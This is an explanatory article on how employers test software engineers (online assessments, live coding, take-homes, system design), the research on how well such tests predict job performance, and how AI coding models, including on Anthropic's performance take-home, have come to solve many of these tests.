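# Hiring software engineers when AI can write code: coding interviews, take-home tasks and cheating

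## How do employers test programmers?

A technical interview is any stage of hiring in which an employer tests a candidate's ability to design, write and maintain computer programs. Most software companies give candidates several such tests before making an offer, and most of the tests involve writing code. Employers used these tests long before AI models could write much of that code, and now that the models can, it is unclear what the tests still measure.

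Employers usually screen résumés first, then give an online assessment, one or more live coding interviews, and a final round that adds system design and behavioural interviews. Some also set a take-home task. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026), which used records from the recruiting software company Ashby, found that technical hires took a median of 40 days from application to accepted offer and went through five interview sessions on average.

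### The stages in order

The candidate first sends a résumé, which a recruiter, or software that looks for keywords, compares with the job description. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this review takes about a week, and a short call about the candidate's experience and motives follows, according to the company's *Interview guide*. A résumé takes little effort on either side, but employers receive a great many. An engineering manager at Spotify told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, that a single role drew 1,700 applicants in 15 hours. In Perry's data, only 3.6% of applications for technical jobs led to an interview in early 2026, and in Gem's *Talent Intelligence Report* (2026), one engineering applicant in 500 got the job. Employers use the screen to find people with roughly the right background, but it is crude. Brown and Vaishampayan (2025) point out in *Towards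 Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* that a keyword system can drop an able programmer whose résumé lacks one expected word.

Many large employers next send a link to an online assessment, a timed programming test that the candidate takes alone in a browser. Software scores it by running the candidate's code on a set of inputs and checking the outputs. Amazon requires one from everybody who applies for its mid-level engineering job. According to Amazon's *Online Assessment Prep*, candidates get 90 minutes for two coding questions and then spend about 25 minutes on system design and working style. They have seven days to take the test and hear back within two days of finishing. *What to expect when you take the General Coding Assessment (GCA)*, from the testing company CodeSignal, describes a similar test with four questions in 70 minutes. Each additional test costs the employer almost nothing,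 so it can afford to test thousands of people just to find out which of them can write working code.

The questions are often LeetCode-style, meaning short algorithm puzzles like those on practice sites such as LeetCode. A standard one is "Two Sum", which Bloom Institute of Technology's *Sprint Challenge* recommends as practice for the CodeSignal test. The programmer is given a list of numbers and a target, and must find the two numbers that add up to the target. For the list 4, 11, 7, 2 and the target 9, the answer is 7 and 2.

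The obvious solution tries every pair, which for 10,000 numbers can mean about 50 million additions. A faster one goes through the list once and stores each number in a hash table, a structure in which a program can find an item almost immediately, however many items it holds. At 4, the program looks for a 5 to make 9, doesn't find one, and stores the 4. It then looks for −2 at 11 and 2 at 7, finds neither, and stores the 11 and the 7. At 2, it looks for a 7, finds it in the table, and stops. This method needs at most 10,000 look-ups for 10,000 numbers. Someone who already knows it can write the program in minutes, and Brown and Vaishampayan describe candidates who study such puzzles at length but lack the wider expertise the employer wants.

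In a live coding interview, the candidate solves a problem of this sort while an interviewer watches, remotely or in person. The first is often a phone or video call, and more follow in the final round. Each takes around an hour of both the candidate's and an engineer's time. Ammon Bartram, co-founder of the hiring firm Triplebyte, describes the usual interview in *How to Pass a Programming Interview*. The candidate asks questions about the problem, talks through a simple but slow solution and then a faster one, and then writes code, with hints from the interviewer along the way.

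Some interview questions are vague on purpose. Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) describes a new graduate whose Google interviewer pasted in only one sentence, asking how many lines a text would take up at a given width. A careful candidate would ask whether words may break across lines and whether every letter is equally wide, but this one rushed into code and needed a hint. Interviewers want to see how a person reasons and explains, which a finished program does not show. *A Senior Engineer’s Guide to Google’s Interview Process and Questions*, from the mock-interview company interviewing.io, quotes a Google interviewer who had passed more people who found the best solution without coding it than people who found it and coded it.

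A take-home task is a programming assignment that candidates do unsupervised in their own time. It is a kind of work sample, a test in which the candidate does part of the job. Osman's *Technical Interview Formats*, a chapter of a 2022 hiring handbook, gives building a simple calculator that runs in a web browser as a typical assignment. Candidates usually have between a day and several days. Afterwards, an interviewer reads the code with them and asks what shortcuts they took and what they would do with another ten hours.

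GitHub, the code-hosting company, described its version in 2022. The candidate picks a programming language and receives a small codebase with an exercise in it, and a timer starts. They may use any editor and look things up on the internet. They hand in the work as a pull request, the usual way programmers submit changes for colleagues to review. Software removes the candidate's name and runs automatic tests, and an engineer marks the result against a fixed scorecard.

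Take-home tasks resemble real work more closely than puzzles do, but they take a lot of candidates' time. Osman points out that, given 48 hours, one person may spend two of them on the task and another forty, which makes the results hard to compare. At Dropbox, about 20% of candidates never finished the assignment and only about 10% passed. At that rate, candidates spend about 150 hours on a 15-hour task for each person who passes. Dropbox moved away from take-homes before ChatGPT existed because it could not contain the cheating. Westmark (2026), in *Recruiting Operations Benchmarks*, also used Ashby's records and found a take-home in the history of about 13% of hires.

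System design interviews involve little or no code. The interviewer asks how the candidate would build something large, such as Facebook Messenger, and the candidate sketches the parts and explains how they fit together. Some questions leave out a crucial detail that the candidate has to ask about. In an example from the interviewing.io guide, a service relies on an outside supplier, and the candidate can't say how reliable the service will be without asking what reliability the supplier promises. Bartram thinks interviewers care less about the design than about whether the candidate can discuss its trade-offs. These rounds also take about an hour, usually with an experienced engineer, and they count for more in senior jobs.

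The behavioural round covers how the candidate has worked with other people. "Tell me about a time you received negative feedback" is a common opening question. Amazon asks such questions because "past behavior is an indicator of future success", according to its *SDE II Interview Prep*, and each of the four 55-minute interviews in its final round typically includes two or three of them. Google gives the round much less weight and sometimes skips it. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against the same standard. Interviews are often less structured than this, and one Google interviewer told interviewing.io that "everyone can ask whatever they want".

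At Google, each interviewer rates the candidate on a seven-point scale, then a committee of four or five people who have never met the candidate reads the file and must agree on whether to hire. Amazon promises an answer within five business days of the last interview. The employer has usually spent far more time on the process than the successful candidate. Perry found that employers interviewed 17.6 applicants and held 23.3 hours of interviews for each technical hire, while the person hired spent about 3.5 hours in interviews. The 3.5 hours excludes any online assessment, take-home task or practice.

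### Why employers test at all

Résumés are hard to check. Brown and Vaishampayan cite an estimate from the job site Indeed that about 40% of candidates lie on theirs. Interviews about past projects have the same problem. In Bartram's experience, many candidates exaggerate small projects, and the interviewer has no way to tell.

Hiring the wrong person is expensive because the employer may not find out for some time, while it pays for salary and training. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which gave economists their standard account of this problem, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer does not know how productive a person will be. The employer therefore looks for a signal, something it can observe that separates good candidates from weaker ones because the weaker ones find it harder to produce.

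In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger ones ½, in money and effort together. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units and a wage of 1 to everybody else. A weaker worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the wage of 1 without it. A stronger worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. So only the stronger workers get the education, and the employer's guess about each worker is right. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1, the weaker workers would get the education too, and the employer could no longer use it to tell the two groups apart.

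The same reasoning applies to a programming test, with practice and effort in place of education. The test can work as a signal even if it doesn't resemble the job, but only if weaker programmers find it harder to pass. If passing becomes equally easy for everyone, the test no longer separates stronger programmers from weaker ones.

### How to tell whether a test works

The usual measure of a selection test is its validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance in the job. Employers calculate it by comparing the scores of people they hired with a later measure of performance, such as supervisors' ratings or, in a sales job, sales per hour. Criteria Corp's *The Definitive Guide to Pre-Employment Testing* gives the full range of a correlation as −1 to +1, but a useful test falls between 0 and 1. At 0, scores have no linear relation to performance,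 and at 1 they predict it perfectly. At 0.5, scores account for a quarter of the variation in performance (0.5 squared), and the rest comes from things the test missed. Researchers have measured different coefficients for different test formats and still argue over some of them.

An employer can hire a poor candidate (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). For any given test, raising the pass mark reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Dropbox moved its hard questions to the first phone interview, hoping to save time later. Fewer weak candidates passed, but fewer good ones did too, because a good candidate given two hard questions would typically do well on one and struggle with the other, and a short screen might contain only the wrong one. Employers eventually notice a poor hire, but they seldom learn that they rejected a good candidate. Triplebyte, unusually,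 could see these rejections because it sent the same people to several companies. Bartram told Osman that it was common for one company to reject someone at the first screen and another to find them very strong.

### Why these formats spread, and how they went remote

Employers use coding puzzles largely because they are convenient. Osman calls coding questions the easiest kind to set and to assess. A puzzle fits into an hour, works in almost any programming language and requires no knowledge of the employer's own systems, so a large company can train a pool of interchangeable interviewers. Triplebyte collected the questions its candidates were asked at other companies, and over 70% were about algorithms. Programmers have complained about this for years. Their favourite example is Max Howell, who wrote Homebrew, a tool for installing software that most of Google's engineers used. He did not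 get a job at Google after he could not invert a binary tree on a whiteboard.

Until 2020 the final round normally took place in the employer's office. The pandemic moved it to video calls, and some final interviews are still remote. OpenAI's last four to six hours with four to six people and are online by default, though candidates may come to the office. The interviewing.io guide reports that more Google candidates have received offers a level below the one they applied for since remote interviews spread, apparently because the company believes it learns less about people over video. Cheating was not yet the main worry in 2022, when Osman wrote that live coding left "little room for cheating" because somebody was watching. The Pragmatic Engineer (2025) later asked whether in-person interviews were coming back.

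### AI models and coding agents

The relevant AI models are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train them first to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, including published code, and then to follow instructions. The user types a request in ordinary language and gets an answer within seconds. Somebody who pastes in "Two Sum" gets the hash-table solution, with an explanation they could read aloud to an interviewer.

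A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Ordinary software connects the model to a set of files, carries out the model's commands, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests, and returns the results. The model uses each result to choose its next step, until the program works or the model stops without finishing it. A candidate can give an agent the whole brief for the browser calculator and get back a finished program.

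Spence's reasoning suggests that a signal becomes less useful when everybody can produce it with almost no effort, and there is some evidence of this from programmers' job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for one-off tasks. Before language models came into wide use, an application tailored one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the asking price by $26, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would finish the job. After the models arrived, employers put much less value on it, and it no longer predicted completion. In a simulation of the earlier market without the written signal, clients hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The size of the effect may not carry over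 to coding tests, because written applications are far easier to produce with AI than a performance in front of an interviewer.

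## How well did coding tests predict job performance before AI?

Psychologists have measured how well hiring tests predict job performance since the early twentieth century, mostly by comparing scores with supervisors' ratings. Across jobs of all kinds, structured interviews and work samples predict performance fairly well. There is much less evidence on coding interviews, and most of it concerns practice scores, job offers or salaries. Few studies have measured how well programmers performed after they were hired.

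### Evidence from all kinds of jobs

The most quoted figures come from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. It relied on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, because a single study typically covered only 40 to 70 employees and its result could be far off by chance. Work samples had the highest validity coefficient, at 0.54, followed by structured interviews and tests of general mental ability, both at 0.51. Unstructured interviews came to 0.38. Schmidt and Hunter gave mental ability tests a special place because the tests were cheap and worked for people with no experience of the job.

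In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) concluded that many of these figures were 0.10 to 0.20 too high. Structured interviews ranked first in their revised estimates, at 0.42.

Both sets of figures start from raw correlations, which researchers then adjust upwards, partly to correct for unreliable performance ratings. Two supervisors often rate the same employee differently, which lowers the measured correlation between test scores and job performance. Researchers therefore divide the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability is roughly how closely two supervisors agree, and Sackett and colleagues usually took it to be 0.60. The square root of 0.60 is about 0.77, so a raw correlation of 0.31 for job knowledge tests becomes 0.40.

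The bigger disagreement is over range restriction. Suppose a company gives a coding test to 200 applicants, hires the 100 with the highest scores, and a year later compares the scores with managers' ratings. It has ratings only for the people it hired, whose scores differ less than those of all 200 applicants, so the correlation comes out lower than if it had hired everybody. Hiring the top half shrinks the spread of scores (the standard deviation) to about 60% of its original size, and the usual correction would then raise the correlation by about two-thirds.

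That correction suits this company, but in about 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses, researchers tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had chosen in some other way, such as by interview. Test scores in such a group vary almost as much as among applicants, unless the interview ranked people in nearly the same order as the test. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between two selection methods were around 0.5. At that level, the spread of test scores shrinks by at most 10%, provided the employer hired more than one applicant in ten. Earlier researchers had calculated a large correction from the few studies that reported the necessary numbers, then applied it to every study. For interviews, the correction came from 14 of 245 studies.

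In those interview studies, the raw correlation for structured interviews was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.37, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues left out the range-restriction correction and averaged the 0.37 with 0.45 from a newer set of studies to get 0.42. The estimate for mental ability tests fell further, from 0.51 to 0.31, because a similar correction had raised the old figure by 42%, so these tests now rank below structured interviews.

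Work samples dropped from first place to fourth because Sackett and colleagues used a later meta-analysis. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.54 came from old data and had no range-restriction correction to remove. The later meta-analysis covered 54 studies, 53 of them on current staff, and found a raw correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliable ratings.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end across workplaces | Expected gain from hiring the top 10% |
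|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.33 |

The last column of the table uses the revised estimates to show how much better than random hires, in standard deviations of job performance, an employer can expect the top 10% of applicants to perform. If scores follow a bell curve, those applicants score about 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant, and Schmidt and Hunter's formula multiplies this by the validity coefficient. A structured interview therefore gives a gain of 1.75 × 0.42, or about 0.74 standard deviations, against 0.58 for a work sample and 0.33 for an unstructured interview. Schmidt and Hunter also estimated that one standard deviation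 of performance in professional and managerial jobs equals 48% of an average worker's output. If that holds for programmers, the people hired would produce about 35%, 28% and 16% more, respectively, than people picked at random. The gain shrinks if the best scorers turn the job down or if the employer has to hire a larger share of applicants. With the same structured interview, hiring the top half gives a gain of only about 0.34 standard deviations.

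Predictions about individuals are much less reliable. If two applicants are picked at random, the one who did better in a structured interview will be the better performer on the job about 64% of the time. For an unstructured interview the figure is 56%, and chance alone would give 50%.

Some researchers think the revision went too far. Oh, Le and Roth argued that range restriction can matter in studies of current staff too. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, agreed, but only for cases where the employer had hired one applicant in ten or fewer, using a measure that correlated above 0.7 with the test. They thought this implausible for the average study. The three methods relevant here rank in much the same order whoever is right. With a modest correction for range restriction and a lower figure for the reliability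 of ratings, Sackett and colleagues estimated correlations with job performance of 0.48 for structured interviews, 0.36 for work samples and 0.22 for unstructured interviews.

Mental ability tests may also predict performance better in programming than in the average job. Schmidt and Hunter reported that these tests had a validity of 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs and only 0.23 in unskilled ones, and programming is much closer to the professional end. But a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, which Sackett and colleagues cite, put the average validity at 0.23. The meta-analysis suggests that teamwork may now count for more in what employers mean by good performance.

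Results vary widely around all these averages. In the middle 80% of workplaces, the validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66. For an employer hiring the top 10% of applicants, that means a gain of 0.32 to 1.16 standard deviations in job performance. Sackett and colleagues think some of this variation comes from how carefully employers design their interviews and train their interviewers, so a company that copies another's interview format may not get the same results.

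The table has no row for coding interviews. A take-home task is a work sample, and the more consistent live coding interviews count as structured interviews. LeetCode-style questions are harder to classify because they test both general reasoning and knowledge of algorithms, which some programming jobs need. Sackett and colleagues found that methods that sample the work itself tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. A LeetCode-style question could be either, depending on how much of the job consists of writing algorithms.

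### Evidence on programmers

Employers tested programmers' aptitude long before they held coding interviews. IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test, from the 1950s, had number series, figure puzzles and arithmetic, but no programming. *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test* (Duvall, 1981) examined a later aptitude test, taken by 32 programmers at a tax-processing company. Their scores did not predict how their supervisors rated them.

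Duvall's study was too small to show that the test was useless. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. If the true raw correlation had been 0.26, the average for work samples, a study of that size would have found no significant correlation about 70% of the time. *Validation of a Selection Battery for Computer Programmers* (Tuseth, 1979) was not much larger, with 38 staff at a food retailer.

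Schmidt, Gast-Rosenberg and Hunter (1980) pooled earlier studies of programmer aptitude tests. They concluded that the tests predicted performance and that small samples explained most of the disagreement between studies. Hunter and Hunter (1984) cited this work when they argued that ability tests were valid for most jobs. The 1980 estimates are probably too high, because they come from a line of research whose corrections Sackett and colleagues later criticised. Even if they are accurate, they show only that people who reason well tend to make better programmers, not whether watching someone write code for 45 minutes improves the prediction.

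Google is one of the few software companies to have compared its interviews with later job performance and discussed the result publicly. Laszlo Bock, then its head of people operations, told The New York Times in 2013 that brainteasers, such as how many golf balls would fit into an aeroplane, were a waste of time and predicted nothing. He also said that Google had looked at tens of thousands of interviews and found no relationship between interviewers' scores and how people later did in the job. But Google could only follow the people it had hired, nearly all of whom had done well in their interviews. The range-restriction problem applies again, and it could be severe here because Google used the interviews to choose them. Brainteasers also differ from coding questions, so the finding about them is little evidence of how well LeetCode questions predict performance.

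Google noticed that, among its own staff, success in programming contests went with worse job performance. Erik Bernhardsson, an engineer who had conducted about 2,000 interviews, suggests in *Interviewing is a noisy prediction problem* (2018) that a company's hiring process can produce this pattern even if contest skill is useful, because people who are weak at teamwork get hired only if they are very good at contests. Suppose that job performance equals contest skill plus twice teamwork skill, and that the employer hires anyone whose two skills add up to at least 8. It hires one person with 8 for contests and 0 for teamwork, another with 4 and 4, and a third with 0 and 8. Their performance comes to 8, 12 and 16. Among these three, the better someone is at contests, the worse they do at work, although more contest skill would improve each person's performance.

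Interview scores are also unstable. On interviewing.io, engineers do practice interviews with a different interviewer each time, who rates their technical ability from 1 to 4. A 3 or above generally means they did well enough to move forward. Many users do several interviews, and the company's *technical interview performance really is kind of arbitrary* reports that the same person's scores vary widely. Tech in Japan's *Stone, scissors, paper, job interviews, Spock*, which appears to be a translation of interviewing.io's analysis, says about 25% of people had steady scores. Some of the variation must reflect real changes in performance, since people use the site to improve and the questions differ in difficulty.

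Inconsistent scoring limits how well an interview can predict job performance. For example, a coding interview might correlate at 0.42 with job performance if interviewers could measure skill perfectly. If two interviewers' scores for the same candidate correlate at only 0.5, the validity of a single interview falls to 0.42 × √0.5, or about 0.30. Averaging the scores from four such interviews raises it to about 0.38. This is a good reason to hold several rounds, but it only works if the interviewers score independently. Bernhardsson adds that the rounds should measure different things, because interviews that overlap heavily add less.

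### What happens when somebody is watching

Stress is one source of instability. In *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues (2020) describe a randomised trial in which 48 computer science students each solved a programming problem on a whiteboard. Half had to explain their thinking aloud while an interviewer watched, as in a normal live coding interview. The other half worked alone in a private room and did not have to explain anything. The researchers scored the solutions for whether they worked and how efficient they were.

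Students with an interviewer in the room performed less than half as well as those who worked alone. They also showed more stress and greater mental effort. In SHRM's *How to Fix Technical Interviews*, Chris Parnin, one of the researchers, said nearly twice as many participants failed to solve the problem correctly when watched. According to NC State's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills*, every woman in the watched group failed and every woman in the private group passed. Parnin said the sample was too small to draw firm conclusions from this.

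The researchers attributed the drop to the interviewer's presence, but only the watched students had to talk while they worked, which is hard even for someone who isn't nervous. Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) later compared two groups who both had to think aloud, one in front of an experimenter and the other alone while recording their screens. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) reviews this research and describes recorded interviews as a promising way to reduce anxiety while still letting employers hear how candidates reason.

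The 2020 experiment measured only interview performance and didn't follow the students into jobs. If nerves in front of an interviewer have nothing to do with programming ability, they add noise to the score and make the interview a worse predictor. Parnin reads the result this way and thinks companies are missing out on good programmers. An employer could answer that engineers have to explain their code to colleagues, sometimes under pressure, and that a person who freezes in an interview may also freeze in a meeting. The experiment can't show which view is right. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, went blank in an interview on a topic they had taught two of the panel members, their boss and a colleague, six months earlier. This is only one anecdote, but the commenter had evidently been able to explain the topic at work.

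*Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*, Behroozi's 2022 doctoral dissertation, recommends testing technical and communication skills in separate sessions. It also advises interviewers to work with the candidate on a problem from the team's everyday work instead of supervising.

### Few studies follow people into the job

Most of the programming data do not measure performance on the job. interviewing.io has scores from practice interviews, and it has compared users' LeetCode ratings with those scores and with whether they worked at one of the largest technology companies. Cat Hicks, in an article on freeCodeCamp, compared the average interview scores of the site's users with their current salaries. The article did not match each interview with the salary for the same job, partly because individual scores varied so much. Salary partly reflects how much employers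 value a person, but it also depends on location and negotiation. If people who interview well get better-paid jobs, interview scores will also correlate with salary whether or not those people are better engineers.

Evidence that a coding test predicts who gets job offers is mostly evidence that it resembles other coding tests. If every company asks LeetCode-style questions, someone who has practised many of them will pass a lot of interviews.

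A better study would give every applicant the test, hide the scores from the people making the hiring decision, and compare the scores with performance a year or two later. Hiding the scores matters because it removes most of the range restriction. The U.S. Employment Service did something like this with its general aptitude battery, in more than 700 studies over several decades. In some of them, applicants took the test but the employer never saw the results. In most, the researchers tested people who already had the job. Romaniuk notes that comparatively few studies have examined how software employers apply what psychologists know about selection. (Romaniuk's own survey is unsafe to rely on, because for each period it covered, every one of the 911 respondents gave identical answers to four different questions about job relevance.)

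Software companies have little reason to run such a study. They would have to hire some people who had failed the test, and Bernhardsson points out that performance is hard to measure even after someone has joined. A company that has good data may prefer to keep it private. Anthropic said that scores on its take-home task predicted how engineers did in the job, and other employers put great trust in a history of open-source work. In Bernhardsson's experience, the link between doing very well in interviews and doing very well at work was "really weak".

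### The argument over algorithm questions

Many programmers dislike algorithm questions. *Hiring is Broken* (Behroozi, Parnin and Barik, 2019) collected 46,115 comments about technical interviews, posted on Hacker News between 2008 and 2019, and analysed the five most discussed threads in detail. Commenters complained that the problems had little to do with the work, that interviews caused needless anxiety and sometimes humiliation, and that they had to write code without their normal tools. They also objected to the hours of practice and to criteria that rejected good candidates. Because people go to Hacker News to argue, the comments don't show how common these objections are among programmers.

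Behroozi and colleagues open with a puzzle that candidates said they were asked at Apple, Google, Amazon and other companies. The candidate must find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list that includes negative numbers. In the list −2, 1, −3, 4, −1, 2, 1, −5, 4, the answer is 4, −1, 2, 1, which adds up to 6. The fast solution goes through the list once, keeping a running total and remembering the best total so far. It restarts the running total from the current number whenever the previous total is below zero. This takes only a few lines of code, but it is hard to think of on the spot. Jon Bentley, who described the solution in a 1984 column, called the problem "a 'toy'" that had never become part of a real system.

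Bernhardsson thinks complaints like this miss the point, because a question only has to predict how well the person will do the job, even if it isn't realistic. Bernhardsson had some success with online coding tests, which seemed to predict performance fairly well even though they focused too much on algorithms.

Online coding puzzles are also cheap enough that an employer can test everyone who applies and keep only the top 1%, which can make up for low validity. Suppose such a test has a validity of 0.20, compared with 0.42 for a structured interview. The 0.20 is an invented figure, since nobody has published a reliable one for LeetCode-style tests. The top 1% score about 2.67 standard deviations above average on the test, so their expected job performance is 0.53 standard deviations above average. Interviewing everyone and hiring half of them would give a gain of 0.34. This explains why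 a large company might accept a fairly weak test at the start of the hiring process.

Some Hacker News commenters also argued that the questions were relevant to the job. One had written a custom hash table, search algorithms and a parser for real business problems, and would rather hire someone who understood the theory than someone who only knew a popular tool. Another thought algorithm questions made sense for new graduates, who have little experience to discuss, but less sense for senior engineers. Bernhardsson also used online tests mostly for junior candidates, because senior ones often found them offensive, but worried that new graduates do well on algorithms simply because they have just taken the course.

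A problem that depends on one trick gives the interviewer very little information in an hour, because the candidate either sees the trick or doesn't. Bernhardsson prefers to print out 10 to 15 short pieces of code and ask what each one does and whether it has any bugs. Reading code is quicker than writing it, so a candidate can cover many topics in one interview. One lucky or unlucky question then affects the result far less, much as averaging several interviews reduces noise.

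The objection to coding tests that employers should worry about most is that practice can raise scores without improving job skills. Sackett and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests by studying, because an employer can then tell a rejected candidate what to work on. Studying for a real work sample also makes a person better at the job, but studying for puzzles may only make them better at puzzles. Behroozi told NC State that the system gives "a particularly large advantage" to people who can afford to stop working and do nothing but prepare. An engineer with a full-time job and small children may be just as able but have far fewer evenings to spend on LeetCode. This makes the test a weaker signal of ability, because scores partly reflect how much time candidates have to practice.

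## How much of a coding test can AI do on its own?

AI models can now do most short coding tests without help, often better than the candidates. In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped giving candidates coding interviews. His *Hunger beats tenure* (2026) describes small coding challenges as a once "weak but useful predictor" of success that stopped being useful when Claude became better at them than people. Longer tests remained useful for a while. Models still do worse on large jobs where nobody has written down everything that matters, but those jobs are hard to fit into an interview.

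### Why some tests are easier for a model

A model does best when the problem statement contains everything it needs. In "Two Sum", for example, a few sentences give the input, the output and the rule for a correct answer. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reports that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications. They have more trouble working out what a user wants but hasn't said.

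AI also does better on a problem when many people have published solutions to similar ones, because models learn from published code. In 2023 Anthropic's live interview questions covered common tasks, and early Claude models had learned enough about those tasks to solve them easily. Tristan Hume, a lead on the company's performance optimization team, wrote a new question based on an obscure problem from work, which required more reasoning and less knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. According to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026, Anthropic still used the question because models could solve its other live questions too.

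Coding agents benefit a lot when software can check their results, because they can keep improving their score until time runs out. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* describes a more systematic version of this, in which software repeatedly takes a program from a collection, has a language model alter it, scores the result, and keeps or discards it.

Short time limits also favour models, because people read slowly. In a two-hour test Hume ran, candidates typically spent about half the time understanding the problem before they improved anything.

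Online assessments have all of these features, and candidates take them alone. Someone with four questions and 70 minutes can paste each question into a model and spend the remaining time checking the answers. Take-home tasks are also unsupervised, but their length used to give them some protection. Early models could write a short function but were much worse at building and debugging a whole program. Coding agents removed most of that protection. Cheating in a live coding interview is harder because the candidate has to relay the model's answers while an interviewer listens, though some candidates manage it.

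### Anthropic's take-home task

The best-documented case of models becoming too good for a hiring test is Anthropic's take-home task for performance engineers, who make software run faster on particular hardware. In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and had too few of these engineers for the chips it was buying. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter and got more promising ones than the usual interviews could handle, so he spent two weeks writing the test.

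Candidates had four hours and worked in their own editor with nobody watching. They could use AI, although Anthropic normally tells candidates to do take-home tasks without it. Hume expected that a model couldn't finish a long problem alone, so candidates would still have to show their own skill. The problem also gave them many separate chances to improve the program, so a good score didn't depend on a single insight, and it was deep enough that even strong candidates wouldn't finish.

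The test runs on an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated with a Python program. The chip has features similar to those of the chips companies use to train AI models. It can apply one instruction to eight numbers at once. It can also carry out several instructions in each clock cycle, including two memory look-ups, and the programmer has to decide which ones go together. An instruction that needs another's result has to wait for a later cycle, so a good programmer fills the gap with work on other numbers. The score is the number of cycles the finished program takes, and lower is better.

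In the version Anthropic later published, the program moves 256 numbers down a branching tree for 16 rounds, which makes 4,096 steps. At each step, it looks up the value at a number's current position, mixes the two with a fixed series of arithmetic operations, and uses the result to choose the next branch. The starting program does the steps one at a time and takes 147,734 cycles, according to documentation of the challenge hosted by Mintlify, or about 36 cycles per step.

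At two look-ups per cycle, 4,096 look-ups would take 2,048 cycles, but *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explains how to do fewer look-ups. In the first round, all 256 numbers are at the top of the tree and use the same value, so the program can load it once. In the second round there are only two possible values, so the program can load both and use arithmetic to choose between them. This takes more work at each level because the number of possible values doubles, but it is worthwhile for more than 280 of the 512 groups of eight look-ups. The remaining groups, at most 232, need at most 1,856 look-ups, which take at most 928 cycles. Most of the difficulty is in fitting all the other arithmetic into those same cycles.

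About 1,000 candidates took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineers. Hume says it "proved predictive", but the evidence is anecdotal. One candidate from the Twitter group scored far higher than everyone else, joined in February 2024, and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university, and Hume says the test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. He doesn't report a validity coefficient or say how the hires with middling scores turned out. Like Google's study of its own interviews, this evidence covers only people the company hired.

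By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher if they had given the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, which scored higher than almost every human had in four hours.

Hume used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle, and started a new version of the test there. Candidates now received much faster starting code, which ran in 18,532 cycles, and the simulated chip had new features. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because candidates took weeks to find a free four-hour slot. The second version put more weight on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code. It lasted several months.

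Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped, as most people did, at what looked like a hard limit on memory traffic. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way around the limit, and by the end of two hours it had matched the best human result of about 1,790 cycles. Doing every look-up would take at least 2,048 cycles, so it must have avoided some of them. Opus 4 had reached only 2,164 cycles after many hours in software that let it use far more computing power. The candidate with the best human result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

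Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume rejected the idea. Others suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat Claude, but Hume expected Claude to work so fast that candidates would spend the test trying to understand what it had already done. Hume decided to write a new problem instead.

Hume first tried one of the harder optimizations from past work at Anthropic, which involved rearranging a grid of data on a chip without sending too many requests to the same part of memory at once. Claude built a simplified version of the problem in under a day. Opus 4.5 then avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole calculation instead of the data, which had not occurred to Hume. Hume changed the rules to block that approach, and Opus 4.5 seemed to get stuck, but it solved the problem when given longer to reason. Hume concluded that the model had plenty of examples in its training data,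 because engineers on many kinds of chip had struggled with the same problem.

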